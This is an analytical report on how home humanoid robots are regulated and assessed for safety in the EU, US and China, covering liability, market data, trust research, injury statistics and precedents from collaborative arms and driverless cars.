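An independent body must assess six categories of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. Most are familiar hazards, such as vehicle lifts, but two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, whether sold separately or built into a machine. Under the regulation's annexes, listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the body can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check every unit. Checking every unit would be impractical for thousands of home robots.

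Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Suppose a robot detects children with a neural network that the maker stops training before the sale. On a narrow reading, the network needs no outside check because it no longer evolves. On a wide reading, it needs one because it learned its behaviour from data. Intertek notes that the vast majority of AI in use is of this kind.

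The regulation's safety annex, quoted by IBF Solutions, refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's lifetime, which favours the narrow reading. But the reasons given for the check, which include opacity and dependence on data, favour the wide one, because a network that has stopped learning is just as opaque as one that continues. The wide reading makes more sense for safety, particularly when the maker can replace the network overnight. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious maker would ask for the check.

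The check applies only to learned software that performs a safety function. If a simple monitor limits the arm's speed, the maker can do its own assessment of the learned controller. An outside body might therefore never examine that controller, even though it determines, for example, whether the robot pours limescale remover into a bucket of bleach.

The need for outside assessment could discourage companies from adding a useful safety feature. A company that relies only on a conventional laser scanner can assess its own robot, while one that adds a learned detector to find children on the sofa may need an outside body to do so. The second company could avoid this by treating the detector as an extra that its risk assessment doesn't rely on, but then it would have less reason to prove that the detector works.

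The Commission could require outside checks for all home humanoids by adding them to the list. The law allows this for categories with a serious inherent risk if, for example, there are no harmonised standards or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Home humanoids arguably meet both conditions. But the Commission also has to consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and there is almost none for them.

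### The AI Act's later dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" AI. AI that serves as a safety component in a machine is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. Under a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Other products with high-risk AI safety components must meet the AI Act's duties from the same date.

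Under the amendment, the outside check applies about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements do. During that time, a maker can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, if the Commission has listed any that fit. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that none of the harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation covers AI yet, but that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

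Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct scope "so concerning" because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk organization, in effect argues that legislators moved the duties rather than abolished them. Both have a point, since the protection will depend on how faithfully the Commission copies the requirements. For homes, the most valuable requirements would be to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, because nobody now has to investigate when a robot injures a child at home. But those duties would apply only to high-risk AI, so they might not cover a robot without a learned safety function.

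A home robot classed as an appliance might avoid the AI requirements entirely. The Machinery Regulation requires the outside check for learned safety functions, while the EU's radio equipment rules normally let makers assess physical safety themselves. The amended AI Act also disregards outside assessments required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. How the authorities classify home humanoids may therefore matter more than the details of the AI Act.

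### What happens after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 rules, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. It also makes a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls, or from a failure to provide security updates.

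Suppose a robot's elbow crushes a toddler's finger, and only the maker has the logs. Under the new directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is at least likely to be right. This should help families when the evidence is hard to extract from a learned controller.

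Following a voluntary standard does not protect a maker from such a claim. A maker can usually argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can limit this defence. The defence would be weak for the elbow because the danger is well known. It might be stronger if a learned controller misread a new cleaning product in a way that no test had revealed.

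Liability gives makers a reason to be careful even where no standard applies. But it works slowly, and a start-up that goes bankrupt after one bad accident may have no money left to pay claims. Compulsory insurance would help cover those claims, and insurers would have a reason to ask for test results before the robots went on sale.

### The United States and China

American law treats the same robot differently at work and at home. OSHA does not approve robots before sale, but it can inspect a warehouse and penalize the employer before anyone gets hurt. Industry also has a more complete set of standards. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a trade association finished a series on industrial mobile robots with a part on the duties of the companies that use them. Families could not be expected to follow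 a similar standard.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the relevant agency for robots in homes. It can issue mandatory standards but has none for home robots. The law generally requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk adequately and most companies would follow it. Most of the agency's power applies after a product is sold. A company must report within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. Injured families can also sue under state law. A careful company might well test its robot as thoroughly as European law requires, but federal law does not require it to show anyone the results before selling the robot.

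Before a new humanoid goes on sale, the federal government may ask where it was built, because of the FCC's ban, but not how much force it exerts in a collision.

China has taken a third approach. On 28 February 2026, its industry ministry released a national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes the system's six parts, which range from terminology and components to safety, ethics and particular uses, including household service. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users helped develop the system, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot.

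The system grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, much as carmakers grade automated driving. The grade stays with the robot wherever it is used, whereas ISO's industrial standards require an assessment of each application at its site. This suits homes in one respect, since nobody assesses each kitchen. But the grade doesn't measure safety. A level 4 robot that can cook has more ways to hurt somebody than a level 1 robot that carries towels, so a buyer who took a higher level to mean "safer" could choose the wrong robot.

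The system seems less complete than Robot Today says, because a "standard system" in China is usually a plan for a family of standards, many of them not yet written. The system's value for home safety will depend on whether those standards include tests, for example of how a robot behaves near a five-year-old.

### One humanoid on two routes

Suppose a company wants to sell a two-legged, 30-kilogram humanoid in Germany and Ohio in spring 2027. The robot has a learned controller, a simple monitor with a laser scanner, and a neural network that finds children the scanner would miss. The company also sells it to warehouses.

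In Germany, the route would look like this:

1. The company classifies the robot as machinery, since it would be hard to argue that a warehouse robot is purely a household appliance.
2. It assesses the risks, including those from children, foreseeable misuse and planned updates.
3. It tests the robot, following ISO 13482 where it can and inventing its own tests where no standard has one.
4. Because the child detector is a learned safety function, it asks an independent body to assess it.
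5. It completes the technical file, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and starts selling.
6. After the sale, it answers to the market authorities and to injured customers, and it has to meet most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties if it launches a new model after 11 December 2027.

The Ohio route is shorter. The company needs the FCC's authorization, which is simple only if the robot counts as domestic. It can pay a laboratory to certify the robot to UL 3300, but it can also sell the robot without certification. Once the robot is on sale, the company's main safety duty to the government is to report dangerous defects.

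A company that tested the robot carefully for either market would run into the same missing methods:

| What the company needs to show | Is there an accepted test? |
|---|---|
| The battery and charger are safe | Yes, in electrical standards that the ISO 13482 draft relies on |
| Hot surfaces will not burn people | Yes, in a separate ISO standard |
| The stop button and safety controller are reliable | Yes, using performance levels |
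| The arm does not hit people too hard | Partly; testers can measure the force, but the limits are for healthy adults |
| The robot stays upright when it stops | No; ISO 25785-1 is still a draft and covers only industrial workplaces |
| The learned detector finds a child under a blanket | No; the maker has to agree on the evidence with its certifier |
| The controller recognizes a dangerous request | No; researchers have benchmarks, but no standard sets a pass mark |
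| People stay careful around the robot after six months | No |

The last five rows hardly matter for a robot vacuum, but for the humanoid they include some of the likeliest ways to injure someone.

In Germany, the independent body would examine only the detector, so the company would judge its own tests of falling and dangerous requests. The company could ask a laboratory for a second opinion, but the laboratory would have no agreed pass mark either. An honest company might delay the launch while it gathered evidence, or sell a robot on wheels that carries only laundry. A less careful competitor could write easier tests, declare that its robot had passed them and reach the market first. The authorities could later demand the competitor's technical file and order a recall, but the robots would already be in people's homes.

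## Whether these requirements are what holds home robots back

The careful company in that example would lose months to testing that its competitor skipped. It doesn't follow that safety testing is why so few families own a robot with arms. Someone who thinks so has to defend an argument like this:

1. Home robots lag behind industrial robots.
2. Home robots face harder safety, privacy and security requirements.
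3. The harder requirements cause the lag.

Harder requirements may not be why home robots lag behind industrial ones. A robot that cannot fold a towel would stay out of most homes even if no law or standard applied to it.

### Which home robots lag

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes sales figures every year. The 2025 figures for factories come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the others from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026):

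| Kind of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | +37% |
| Industrial robots | more than 600,000 | +11% |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | not given |

Consumer robots outsold industrial ones by more than 50 to one. Factories use about 5 million robots, and households buy that many every eight weeks at the 2025 rate. Most consumer robots are cheap machines that do one job. Robots for domestic tasks such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns were by far the largest consumer group in 2024, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025).

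The service robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing its reports. For example, it originally reported close to 20 million consumer robots for 2024, but the 37% growth in its newer report implies about 25 million for that year. Still, sampling error could not plausibly reverse a ratio of 50 to one.

So home robots in general do not lag, but those with arms do. Factories install robots with arms by the hundred thousand, while homes have hardly any. Humanoids are rare everywhere. IFR's figure of 7,000 covers robots taller than 140 centimetres that are intended for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, but thinks only a few thousand are working and that people bought most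 of the rest for entertainment. His estimate appears in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis for investors.

### Hard to prove safe, easy to put on sale

Showing that a robot is safe is harder in a kitchen than in a fenced cell, for the reasons in the earlier sections, but the law does not necessarily require more proof before a sale. The United States requires almost no proof of a home robot's physical safety before it is sold, and the standard that best fits such a robot was unfinished when 1X began taking orders for NEO.

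In July 2026, a buyer of 1X's NEO still paid a $200 deposit and then either $20,000 for the robot or $499 a month, according to Mielnik (2026) in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. NEO was still "upcoming" on 3 November, so its delivery record in early December is at most about a month long.

The industrial limits on contact do not seem to have restrained NEO's design much either. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists 1X's own figure for walking speed, 1.4 metres per second, which is more than three times the 0.43 metres per second that the adult chest limit would allow a rigid robot of NEO's weight. NEO is not rigid, and 1X may make it walk more slowly indoors, but nobody made the company establish whether NEO would stay within the limit before it took deposits.

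NEO is not the only example. Agility Robotics complained in testimony to a US Senate committee that a humanoid which continuously sends operating data to a remote server was on sale in the US for less than $20,000. The FCC's ban on new foreign models now keeps some cheap humanoids out of American homes, but for reasons unrelated to physical safety.

Early orders show that neither American law nor the lack of a standard stopped a company from trying to sell a home robot. Safety could still be an obstacle, because a company can take deposits and then be held up by safety problems.

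### What robots can do in late 2026

The main rival explanation is that robots with arms are not yet good enough, or cheap enough, for homes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a factory, where the same parts arrive in the same way all day. If a home robot had the same success rate for each item in a dishwasher, it would mishandle 1.2 items in an average load of 30 and get through only 29% of loads without a mistake. Those mistakes would range from putting a cup in the wrong cupboard to breaking a plate.

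Robots do even better on narrower tasks. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Chinese robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 760, but a family would be very happy with that rate.

General-purpose control is much less reliable. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested general language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Controllers trained specifically for robots might do better, but these requirements cannot explain the 39 failures, because a simulated robot cannot hurt anyone and doesn't have to meet any safety standard.

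1X's NEO still depends on remote operators for some household chores. Vargas judges its hardware impressive but says it needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. More generally, IFR notes that humanoids in current use often require remote control.

Laundry is a good test case because folding it is one of the safest chores a robot could do. The objects are soft, the movements can be slow, and the robot could work in a closed room while everyone is out. If safety requirements were the main obstacle, home robots should already be folding laundry on their own, but 1X still has to offer a human operator.

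Comparing NEO's remote operator with its own software also helps show whether safety requirements hold the robot back. An operator steering NEO through a headset uses the same arms, with the same weight and strength, and should be under the same limits on speed and force. When the operator can fold a shirt and the robot's own software cannot, the software must account for the difference. A company might also want a person in charge as a precaution, but that isn't necessary when the robot is folding shirts in an empty room.

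### What an hour of robot work costs

Cost is easier to study in warehouses, because Agility Robotics, which listed on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, has had to publish its finances. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, summarizes its filing with the US securities regulator, which shows net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. About 63.5% of the sales were to companies with ties to Agility (related parties), according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue was $174,362, and Agility sold no robots.

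Agility's illustrative price for Digit is $8,500 a month. If the robot works 20 hours a day all year, it costs about $14 an hour, compared with about $30.50 for a warehouse worker, including all employment costs. The robot is cheaper only if it works at least 46% as fast as the person.

Humanoid robots may still cost more than workers, even in warehouses. The logistics company GXO runs Agility's best-documented site, in Georgia, where Digits took about 17 months to move their first 100,000 bins. 钛媒体 calculates that this is 196 bins a day, roughly what one worker would move in a single shift. Agility lists three robots there. At the illustrative price, three robots cost about $840 a day, or $4.28 a bin, while a worker on an eight-hour shift would cost about $1.24 a bin. These figures are rough, since GXO may pay a different price, may not always have had three robots, and may not have had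 enough bins to keep them busy. But GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

Homes are worse customers than industrial sites in one respect, because they have far less work for a robot to do. At $499 a month, a robot that did the chores a person could do in an hour each day would cost about $16 per hour of chores. A household might well pay that, and the robot could work slowly because it would have the rest of the day to finish. At Digit's price, the same hour of chores would cost about $280.

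If 1X pays its remote operators $20 an hour, a customer's whole subscription would cover 25 hours of operator time a month, or about 49 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X can afford to use operators as a stopgap while its software improves, but not to do every customer's chores permanently.

### Telling the explanations apart

If requirements cause the lag, and not ability and cost, the pattern of sales should look different:

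| Comparison | If requirements cause the lag | If ability and cost cause it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Robots with arms fill homes where the law asks least | They are rare in homes everywhere | Rare everywhere, including the United States |
| Weight | Heavy robots stay out even when they are as useful and cheap as light ones | Light robots sell because they do simple jobs cheaply | Light ones sell by the million, but no heavy ones are comparably useful and cheap |
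| Task | Robots wait to be allowed to do chores they have mastered | Robots struggle even with harmless chores | Operators still help with laundry |
| Fences | Humanoids spread quickly once a fence deals with the hazard | Humanoids are rare behind fences too | About 7,000 sold for professional work in 2025 |

Comparing home robots by weight does not show whether safety requirements hold them back, because the lightest ones are also the cheapest and do the easiest jobs. Fences solve most of the safety problem in factories, yet factories bought roughly 85 industrial robots for every full-size humanoid that IFR counted. This suggests that safety is not the only thing limiting humanoids, which also compete with a mature product, the ordinary industrial arm behind a fence.

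Comparing countries does not easily show whether regulation slows robot adoption. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, while installations in the EU fell 11%. That fall is hard to attribute to European regulation, because the EU's new Machinery Regulation does not apply until January 2027 and installations in Japan, which is outside the EU, fell 19%. Strict rules evidently do not keep robots out of factories when the robots are worth having. Germany has some of the strictest machinery law in the world, yet it has 469 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, about three times the global average, according to IFR's *Press Releases*.

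Chinese demand for humanoids also depends partly on the state. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, estimates that factories account for about half of it, government and private programmes for 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20%.

The best evidence may come from theme parks, shops and other public venues, which drove most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids that quarter, up 45%, according to Counterpoint Research figures on the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. These venues are full of children and have no integrator's fence around the whole site, so the lack of a standard for robots among the public does not stop people from buying them. But a robot that waves at visitors needs neither strength nor skill, and staff can keep the visitors back. The growth is therefore evidence that buyers will accept humanoids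 near people when the job is easy.

### How requirements could still be the obstacle

Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, takes the opposite view of workplaces. He thinks humanoids are scarce there for reasons other than a lack of intelligence or dexterity, and the headline points to the safety cage. Some customers seem to be waiting for robots that need no barriers. GeekWire quotes Agility as looking forward to working with a partner again once the company launches its first "cooperatively safe" humanoid.

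Agility's order for that robot, Digit 5, is weaker evidence than its value of more than $300 million suggests, because it comes from one related party, covers 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting milestones. Meanwhile, GXO is expanding to two more sites in early 2027 with the older model, Digit 4. If GXO found the barriers intolerable, it would presumably have waited for Digit 5.

A better argument is that safety measures limit a robot's ability. Speed limits and stops near people make it slower, spare sensors make it more expensive, and lighter arms make it weaker. Some of what looks to a buyer like poor ability is therefore a result of making the robot safe. This will matter more as the software improves, because a speed limit reduces the usefulness of a controller that can unload a dishwasher in five minutes much more than that of one that drops a plate a day.

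Liability could hold companies back even where the law sets no requirements before a sale. If a home robot works 1,000 hours a year, seriously injures someone once in a million hours, and each injury costs the maker $2 million, the expected cost is $2,000 per robot per year, a third of NEO's subscription. At one injury per 100,000 hours, it is $20,000 a year, more than three times the subscription. An insurer with no accident records cannot tell which rate applies, so it may assume the higher one or refuse coverage. In a warehouse, the fence keeps the injury rate low, and workers' compensation insurance usually covers an injured employee without a lawsuit against the employer, though the employee may still be able to sue the robot's maker.

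If liability were the main thing holding home robots back, start-ups, which have little to lose, should move first and rich companies should wait. 1X and Tuesday Labs roughly fit that pattern. But when Tesla, which has a great deal to lose, delayed Optimus, it said the hands were still a problem. Tesla might rather admit to bad hands than to a fear of lawsuits, but its explanation is believable. Robot hands are hard to build, and 1X's NEO has human operators partly because hands are also hard to use.

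### When weak rules put buyers off

Home robots may also be held back by having too few requirements. A buyer cannot tell from a product page whether a robot's elbow is safe. Suppose she would pay $20,000 for a safe robot and nothing for a dangerous one, and believes that half of the robots on sale are dangerous. She will offer at most $10,000 for any of them. A maker that has spent heavily on testing cannot sell at that price, though one that has skipped the tests perhaps can. As careful makers leave, the share of dangerous robots rises and the buyer's offer falls further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

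A trustworthy certificate would stop the decline by letting a buyer pay full price for a robot that was worth it. The IFR seems to agree, since it describes standardized safety as essential for humanoids to become practical everyday tools. A warehouse needs the certificate less because, unlike a family, it can hire an inspector and check the robot's record at other sites.

There is little evidence that this is happening. TechRadar's informal poll found many people who wanted a housekeeping robot but were unsure about its use of their data, and similar doubts about physical safety would be natural. NEO's deposits don't settle the question, because a $200 deposit is only 1% of the price and shows interest more than trust. A maker could test the idea by showing an independent laboratory's results to half of its deposit holders and comparing how many in each group pay the remaining $19,800.

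## How the requirements could mature, and in what order

If a laboratory's results persuaded more deposit holders to pay for NEO, 1X would learn that test results help sell robots. The sales would give it no new evidence about whether NEO is safe, because people can misjudge how safe a robot is. Better tests and rules have to make robots safer and give families good reasons to believe that they are.

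### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude: a person expects a machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is an action that trust can prompt. A mother who believes the robot will walk around her toddler trusts it, and if she leaves the two of them in the kitchen while she answers the door, she relies on it. She might rely on it without much trust if she has no other help.

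*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's trustworthiness as how well its body, behaviour and signals help users and bystanders rely on it appropriately in a particular setting. The physical risk has to stay within limits, people have to be able to anticipate the robot's movements, and its appearance has to give them an accurate idea of what it can do. A soft, weak arm could meet the first condition but fail the second. If it carries a cup of tea towards a grandmother, she may not be able to tell whether it will hand her the cup or put it down, and she may grab at it.

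Acceptance is willingness to have the robot around. A family that needs help with the laundry may accept a robot it doesn't trust. It may also turn down a robot it trusts if the flat is too small.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask whether trust varies with ability. Suppose a robot folds towels successfully 99.9% of the time but carries a hot pan safely only 90% of the time. An owner who expects it to succeed 95% of the time at both tasks is about right on average, but the robot will fail with the pan twice as often as the owner expects.

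Researchers could measure calibration by asking owners to predict how often the robot will succeed at each chore and comparing their predictions with test results. Most surveys measure acceptance, meaning whether people want a robot.

### What people say they want

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In a representative German survey, Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026), 48% could imagine using a humanoid at home and 47% could not. In an American one, Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* (2025), 73% said they were unlikely to buy a robot like Tesla's, and 11% said they were likely to. Only the American question was about buying, and some respondents may have been reacting to Tesla. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025) found that cost was the most common worry (60%), ahead of reliability (49%), privacy (48%)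 and the family's safety (43%).

The shape of the robot matters too. Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, showed 76 people AI-generated pictures of humanoids and of single-purpose machines helping older adults with eight tasks. Most people preferred the single-purpose machine for stairs, medicines and vacuuming, while dressing was one of the few tasks where the humanoid did better. Cakmak also asked a panel of people who already had experience of robotic assistance. "Not one of them wanted a humanoid," she says in PC Gamer's *It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it*. The panel's opinion deserves more weight than that of people judging from pictures, because someone who can't get out of a chair can't step back from a robot.

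None of this shows distrust in Lee and See's sense, because home humanoids have no track record for people to underrate. Lee and See describe a clearer case in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the controllers' benefits.

Meeting a robot makes people like robots more, at least if they chose to meet one. Koetsier (2026), in *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, reports a survey in which 78% were negative about humanoids, but 88% of the few who had interacted with one described a positive experience. Park, Van de Zande and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, also conclude that hands-on time with a four-legged robot increases comfort and acceptance. About 10,000 people visited their pop-up laboratory, and a tenth of them drove the robot and answered the questions, according to the RAI Institute. The drivers were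 volunteers, so they were probably keener than the average visitor. Their comfort also doesn't show that the robot is safe, because a robot that never misbehaves in a ten-minute demonstration could still injure someone every 10,000 hours.

### When people trust a machine too much

Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

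Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, looked for something similar at home. They showed 176 people a video in which a talking robot tells its user to take her medicine at 4 pm, but she remembers 5 pm. When asked to imagine themselves in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. Some followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or thought somebody had changed its settings. Having the robot explain itself and show its records did not significantly change people's choices.

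Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust, but the experiment can't quite establish that. The video never shows who is right, and a stored schedule often is more reliable than memory. Taking most medicines an hour early is also fairly harmless. But suspicion didn't always stop people from obeying, which is worrying because a stranger or an abusive partner who had tampered with a robot could exploit the same habit.

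A lovable appearance could make this worse. Ryan Calo's *House Robots Are Coming* discusses the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from one of the Roomba's creators that follows people from room to room and logs information about them. For Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, the central problem is that "someone else designed and controls it" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines*, 2026). Fur raises a family's trust without changing the motors, the cameras or the company. A maker might therefore find it cheaper to make a mediocre robot adorable than to make it reliable.

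In *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), a Cambridge team asked 22 people about small robots that coach users on their wellbeing. The participants worried more about emotional attachment than physical injury, which makes sense for robots less than a metre tall. Their trust depended partly on who would hold the data. Some would have refused a robot that reported to their employer, while a healthcare provider seemed more acceptable. The sample is small and the robots could hardly hurt anyone, but one of the study's four questions, whether the robot is safe and how we can know that, applies just as well to a humanoid with strong arms.

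### What hours without an injury can prove

One answer is to count. Suppose robots work for n hours in homes and nobody suffers a serious injury. The true rate could still be above zero, because the robots may have been lucky. If injuries occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well is:

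r = 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that robots cause less than one serious injury per million hours takes 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working four hours a day accumulate 1.46 million hours a year, so they would need about two years. If one serious injury happened in that time, they would need about 4.7 million hours instead.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for machine controls. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure as the minimum for claiming SIL 1, the lowest grade on a scale that parallels performance levels. That is three times 100,000 hours, because SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

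Even if nobody had been harmed during Agility's 65,000 hours, they would support only a claim of less than one injury per 22,000 hours, and only for a robot behind barriers. The target of one serious injury per million hours is not especially strict. A million home robots that met it, working four hours a day, could seriously injure about 1,460 people a year.

Three things can make a clean record weaker than it looks:

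- **The wrong homes.** If only a tenth of the 3 million hours took place in homes with toddlers, the record supports a claim of less than one injury per 100,000 hours for those homes. Pagliarani and colleagues would have every safety claim specify the users, the task, the surroundings and the kinds of contact it covers.
- **Missing reports.** If the maker hears about only one serious injury in ten, 3 million hours without a report also supports only one per 100,000.
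- **Changed conditions.** Engineers wrote a piece of guidance software for the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it in Ariane 5. The newer rocket picked up sideways speed faster, a number grew too large for the software to store, and the first Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* uses the Ariane case to show that a good operating history can be weak evidence of reliability. Even if the software had worked perfectly on all 116 Ariane 4 flights, at about an hour each, the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one failure per 39 hours. The record was short, and it came from a different rocket than the one that failed. Operating hours from a warehouse robot likewise come from different conditions when someone cites them as evidence for a robot in a kitchen.

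### What an update does to the count

A home robot's behavior can change overnight. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that changes to a robot's perception, control logic or model may invalidate the assumptions behind its safety case. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly says that old evidence can be reused only if the assumptions and statistical bounds behind it still hold.

If the maker of our thousand robots released a new controller every month and had to restart the count each time, no version would collect more than about 122,000 hours. The maker could claim, at best, less than one serious injury per 40,000 hours, however many years the robots ran without hurting anyone.

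An update does not always reset the count. If a separate monitor limits the arm's speed and the update doesn't change that monitor, the old hours still count as evidence about it. But they are much weaker evidence about whether the new controller will mix bleach with limescale remover, since that depends on the part that changed. Makers therefore have good reason to put as much protection as possible in the part they rarely update.

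They can also release updates in stages. Suppose a bad update makes a robot seriously injure someone once in 20,000 hours. Sent to 100,000 robots at once, it would cause about 20 serious injuries a day. Sent first to 1,000 robots for a week, it would cause one or two on average, with about a 75% chance of at least one in time to stop the wider release. This works only if the maker hears about the injury within the week and can restore the old version.

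Staged release catches the bad mistakes in an update, but it can't show that the update meets a standard of one injury per million hours, since a week with 1,000 robots yields only 28,000 hours. To catch the rest, makers need warning signs that are more frequent than injuries, such as every contact that exceeds the force limit, every stumble and every press of the stop button.

An update also leaves the family's trust out of date. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes trust calibration as something people have to keep refining as they use a system. A family may have learned over a year that the robot always waits for the dog. If a new version waits less often, they won't be able to tell from the robot's appearance.

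### Factory arms that work beside people

Industrial robots went through a version of this. The first edition of ISO 10218-1, in 2006, allowed an arm to share a space with workers if, for example, it pushed with no more than 150 newtons. This was a crude rule because it set one force limit for the whole body. Universal Robots sold its first collaborative arm two years later. The 2011 edition replaced the single number with a limit set by risk assessment. ISO published limits for each part of the body in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporated them.

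That took 19 years, and customers were using the arms for eight of those years before the detailed limits existed. A crude, cautious limit let sales begin in a restricted setting, and better measurements followed. So a new kind of robot doesn't have to wait for a finished standard.

But the arms had advantages that a home robot lacks. An integrator assessed each site, the people nearby were adults at work, and an arm bolted to a table stays put when it loses power. Researchers could also measure pain in people much like the ones at risk. A crude limit for homes would have to be lower to compensate. Halving the Magdeburg team's proposed limit for the breastbone would give 55 newtons, which by the usual formula would restrict a 4-kilogram arm to 0.18 metres per second. That is very slow, but the limit need only apply while someone is within reach.

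### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closer precedent, since they operate among children, pets and people who never agreed to be near them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service, each limited to particular areas and conditions. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has also required companies to report crashes.

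A regulator that issues permits can also withdraw them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. The car was trying to reach what its software treated as a safe state. A home robot that tried to reach a safe state by kneeling on whatever was beneath it would make much the same mistake.

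Each permit covers particular areas and conditions, so the authorities can also restrict what a company does without stopping it altogether. The driverless taxi company Waymo has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It has still issued several recalls, including one in December 2025 over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

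The company's own analysis deserves some caution, but the gap is large, and a company can have a strong overall record and still need recalls. Even 200 million miles is too few to compare death rates confidently, because American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and so would cause only two or three over that distance. Home robots will have the same problem, and evidence about bruises will arrive long before evidence about fractures.

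A good safety record doesn't automatically bring trust. In May 2026, 32% of American adults were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 61% were not, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). People can dislike a technology for reasons other than safety, but if Waymo's analyses are right, some of this lack of enthusiasm is probably distrust in Lee and See's sense.

The comparison with homes fails in several ways. Waymo owns its cars, so it can inspect them and recall them all to a depot, whereas a home robot belongs to a family that may have moved. Crashes happen in public, where police, insurers and bystanders notice them. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because governments have counted crashes for decades, but nobody has similar figures for injuries per hour of housework. Roads also have lanes, signs and a shared set of rules, which kitchens lack.

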